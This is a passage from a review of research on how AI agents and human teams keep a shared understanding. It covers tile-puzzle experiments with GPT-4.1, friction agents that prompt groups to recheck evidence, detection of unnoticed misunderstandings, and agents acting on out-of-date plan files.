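As expected, pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board. Unexpectedly, pairs without a shared view used about as many words as the others and made fewer clarifications and repairs. In earlier studies of two people doing similar tasks, partners who could not see the same thing compensated by talking more and checking more often.

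The transcripts suggest why. In one game without a shared view, a person placed a tile and asked the AI Helper, "is that right?" The AI replied that it could not see the board and went straight on to the next tile. It could have found the answer by asking the person to describe the board. As the games went on, people asked for clarification and corrected mistakes less often. Poelitz and colleagues think this was because the AI did not build on their efforts.

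The AI also failed to carry some corrections forward. In one game, a person told the AI Worker to place a cream tile with horizontal lines and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the AI placed the same tile in its original orientation, and the person had to repeat the correction. A robot with this fault might turn back when a rescuer told it that the team had left the east wing, but head there again on its next trip.

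People adapted to the AI more than it adapted to them. Some people adopted the identification numbers the AI used for tiles, even though they then had to remember or look up which tile was which. People shortened their descriptions, for example to "the checkerboard", while the AI kept repeating phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Pairs did not become more accurate over the four puzzles, with or without a shared view.

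The study included no human pairs, so its comparison with human teamwork relies on earlier experiments, many of which used speech. Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results are specific to GPT-4.1 and that other models or instructions might produce different results. Because the target stayed the same throughout each puzzle, the benchmark tests whether partners can repair a misunderstanding about a fixed goal. Researchers could adapt it to study changes of plan by giving the Helper a new target halfway through.

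*The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the uneven effort is common at work too, based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who use language models. The interviewees described having to work out what the model had misunderstood, supply the missing assumptions and steer it back to the task. Some teams reduced this work by having the model restate its assumptions or summarise where the task stood. If the summary includes an abandoned goal, somebody can correct it before the model acts.

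### Agents that make a group stop and check

When members of a group disagree, an agent may be able to help without knowing who is right. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, which they call a friction agent, to interrupt a group when its members' assumptions diverge. The agent looks for a "frictive state", in which one person believes something and another sees evidence against it, and prompts the group to re-examine the evidence without giving the answer.

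One of their tasks is a well-known card puzzle. A group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its other side could break the rule. If two players disagree about the 4, a friction agent might ask what they would learn from turning it over.

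People rarely interrupt one another this way. Recordings of 500 groups solving the puzzle contained about 3.5 such interventions per group, too few to train a model well. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o describe the disagreements in group conversations, write possible interventions and score them. They then paired better interventions with worse ones and swapped in equivalent cards, which produced 68,618 training examples. They produced a similar set for a second task, in which three people use a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks.

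Training adjusts the model to reduce the average value of

loss = (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))².

ΔR measures how much more strongly the new model favours the better intervention over the worse one than the starting model does, when both models are given a description of the disagreement. ΔR′ is the same measurement without the description. The loss is zero when the two add up to 1 ÷ β, which is 0.1 when β = 10. The first term ties the model's response to the particular disagreement, and the second helps it learn from the conversation alone. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in most comparisons.

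To test the friction agent, the researchers had GPT-4o compare its interventions with those of the starting model. They did the same for models trained on the same examples with standard methods.

| Source of the conversations | Friction agent preferred to starting model | Best standard method preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Card puzzle | 75.7% | 70.8% |
| Block weighing, real groups | 90.9% | 89.0% |
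| Block weighing, simulated groups | 91.5% | 83.0% |

GPT-4o had also written and scored the training examples, so these figures partly reflect the friction agent's training to write what GPT-4o rates highly. No group responded to the interventions, so the test could not show whether they helped.

Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, then placed friction agents in groups that could respond to them, made up entirely of language models. Each group talked for ten turns, and the agent intervened every turn. In a second version, the researchers told the members to acknowledge the agent's advice but not act on it, because real people often ignore or reinterpret what they hear. The table gives the share of correct solutions to the card puzzle with the friction agent and two of the alternatives.

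| Agent's training | Ordinary groups | Groups told to ignore the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 48.5% | 52.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation, a standard method | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| Imitation of good conversations | 36.9% | 47.4% |

In the block task, ordinary groups with the friction agent agreed on slightly fewer claims than groups with the standard method (5.1 compared with 5.7), but a smaller share of those claims was wrong (7 per cent compared with 17 per cent). The friction agent therefore seems to have slowed agreement usefully, since quick agreement on a false claim leaves no disagreement for anyone to detect.

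Oddly, groups did better when they were told to ignore the agent. Nath and colleagues suggest that members kept restating and refining their claims, which helped them converge. But scores on the card puzzle also rose with three of the five other agents, so the instruction may have improved the simulated conversations whatever the agent said. The experiment compared intervening agents only with each other and had no groups without one, so it does not show that friction is better than leaving a group alone. The researchers say the next step is trials with people.

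The agent spoke every turn, so the experiment also did not test whether it could choose a good moment to speak. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could stall a group. They suggest allowing an interruption only when a separate program detects that the task is at risk of failure, much as TARS did, or limiting how often the agent can speak.

A friction agent could help when a team adopts a plan outside the agent's library, because it can ask "Are we all still searching the east wing?" without being able to name the new plan. But the training examples were disagreements between other members of the group. An agent that has missed a change of plan would have to question its own belief, which these experiments did not test.

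### When nobody notices the disagreement

Two people can also misunderstand each other without showing it. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) studied this in recordings of people giving each other directions from maps that differed slightly. For example, the guide's map might have two mills and the follower's only the southern one. The guide says "go round the mill", meaning the northern one.

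| | Mill |
|---|---|
| The guide means | Northern |
| The follower understands | Southern |
| The guide thinks the follower understands | Northern |
| The follower thinks the guide means | Southern |

The first two rows differ, so there is a misunderstanding. The third row matches the first and the fourth matches the second, so neither person suspects it. Both will carry on confidently, and the follower may even say "okay". If the guide noticed the misunderstanding, the third row would change to "southern", and the guide could correct the follower.

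Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to fill in what each person thought the other believed. With that information, their system detected 65 per cent of the misunderstandings in the test conversations (45 of 69), compared with 26 per cent without it. In a check of 60 cases, GPT-5's answers matched those of human annotators about 80 per cent of the time.

These results are for recorded conversations, where the system could use later remarks, including those that revealed a misunderstanding. An agent in a live conversation would not have those remarks yet. The 65 per cent figure also leaves out false alarms, which could be numerous because only 69 of the 761 references in the test were misunderstandings. If the system wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, it would raise 69 false alarms along with its 45 correct ones.

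Zhu and colleagues used the estimates to train models to decide when to step in, and found that this worked better and more consistently than ordinary preference training. The models had access only to what one participant could have seen, which is closer to an agent's position in a team. They still learned from stored conversations, and no live team used them.

### Written plans that go out of date

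In many offices, team members write down their goals and then a specification (a more detailed description of what to produce and how), and an agent takes its plan from these files. The shared plan should then be easy to find, but the files go out of date if the team changes its mind and nobody edits them. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research examined this problem in three settings where people worked with language-model agents.

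| Setting | Evidence | Where the plan was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific team analysing biological data | Interviews with four members, five observed sessions and some chat transcripts | A shared store of notes, data definitions and specifications |
| A machine-learning research team | A workshop, interviews with seven members and a survey | Written objectives, slides, chat channels and personal notes |
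| The researchers' own team | Their files, meeting transcripts and reflections from March to October 2026 | A repository called the Assembly, with goals, specifications and instructions for agents |

The scientific team used a routine it called a question loop to find disagreements before an agent began work. The agent asked about the planned analysis one question at a time, and members often gathered around the screen to agree on each answer. This is how the three colleagues discovered that they had three different answers to the same question. Members said they left these sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood.

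The people could resolve their disagreement in this way without the agent learning everything they had decided. The agent had prompted the discussion, but the people debated the options aloud while one person typed, and some of their side decisions and reasons never reached the prompt or the specification. Colleagues who took over the work later had a similar problem, because the code and analyses they received often did not explain why the team had chosen that approach.

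The machine-learning team repaired its misunderstandings mainly in meetings. It set objectives each quarter, planned its work in two-week blocks and met every week, but had few ways to restore a shared understanding between meetings. Agents made this harder by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with, and they had no way to check their output against what the team currently wanted.

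In the Assembly, Lindley and colleagues tried to put as much of the team's thinking as possible where agents could read it. Agents consulted the written goals and specifications first, but these often stayed the same while the team's intent changed in meetings and through work on drafts. The repository contained the meeting transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and it was hard to tell which material an agent was using. People's conversations with agents did not go into the shared record.

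An agent in this position may have the new plan in its files and still follow the old one. This resembles the belief-action gap, except that the agent may never have read the transcript or recognised that the new plan replaced the written goal. Telling agents to follow the most recent document would not solve the problem, because people discuss many ideas in meetings without adopting them, and a goal from March may still be valid in October.

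One of the team's own tasks shows how a file can go out of date without anyone deciding to change it. To prepare for a meeting with an engineering group, the team wrote a goal file, used an agent to turn it into a specification, and had another agent generate a presentation. People often edited such material after an agent had produced it. If they changed the emphasis of the slides but not the specification, an agent that later generated a new version from the specification could bring back the abandoned plan. After the meeting, both files would describe a past event but might look no different from current ones.

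The repairs in the Assembly depended on labels and habits. Some agents wrapped their additions in markers and linked them to log entries so that people could identify and review what an agent had written. This helped keep unreviewed text out of the team's work but did not show whether the goal behind the text was still current. Lindley and colleagues report that outdated goals were notably not repaired.

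One proposal is for systems to track the status of a goal or plan as well as its content. A goal may be current or historical, it may have held up or been replaced as the work developed, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. The proposal treats teamwork as a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, gradually loses it and rebuilds it. An agent should prompt people to rebuild that understanding when the agent is about to rely on a plan of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect other people's work. Handing a task to somebody else is one such moment.

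Lindley and colleagues suggest that the four types of discrepancy from Kowalyshyn and Scheutz could help an agent find possible problems. The agent would still have to judge whether a discrepancy matters for what it is about to do, so that it doesn't ask people about every small difference. For example, if two colleagues disagree about the colour of a chart, the agent can produce a draft and let them change it, but if they disagree about which patients to include in a study, it should ask before it runs the analysis.

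Nobody has tested this framework on new work. Lindley and colleagues developed it partly from the three cases, one of which was their own team, so the same cases cannot confirm it. They also did not measure how often agents acted on outdated goals. A test could have a team change a decision in a meeting while leaving the goal file unchanged, then record whether the agent asks about the goal before acting on it. The researchers would also need to count how often the agent asks when the file is still correct.
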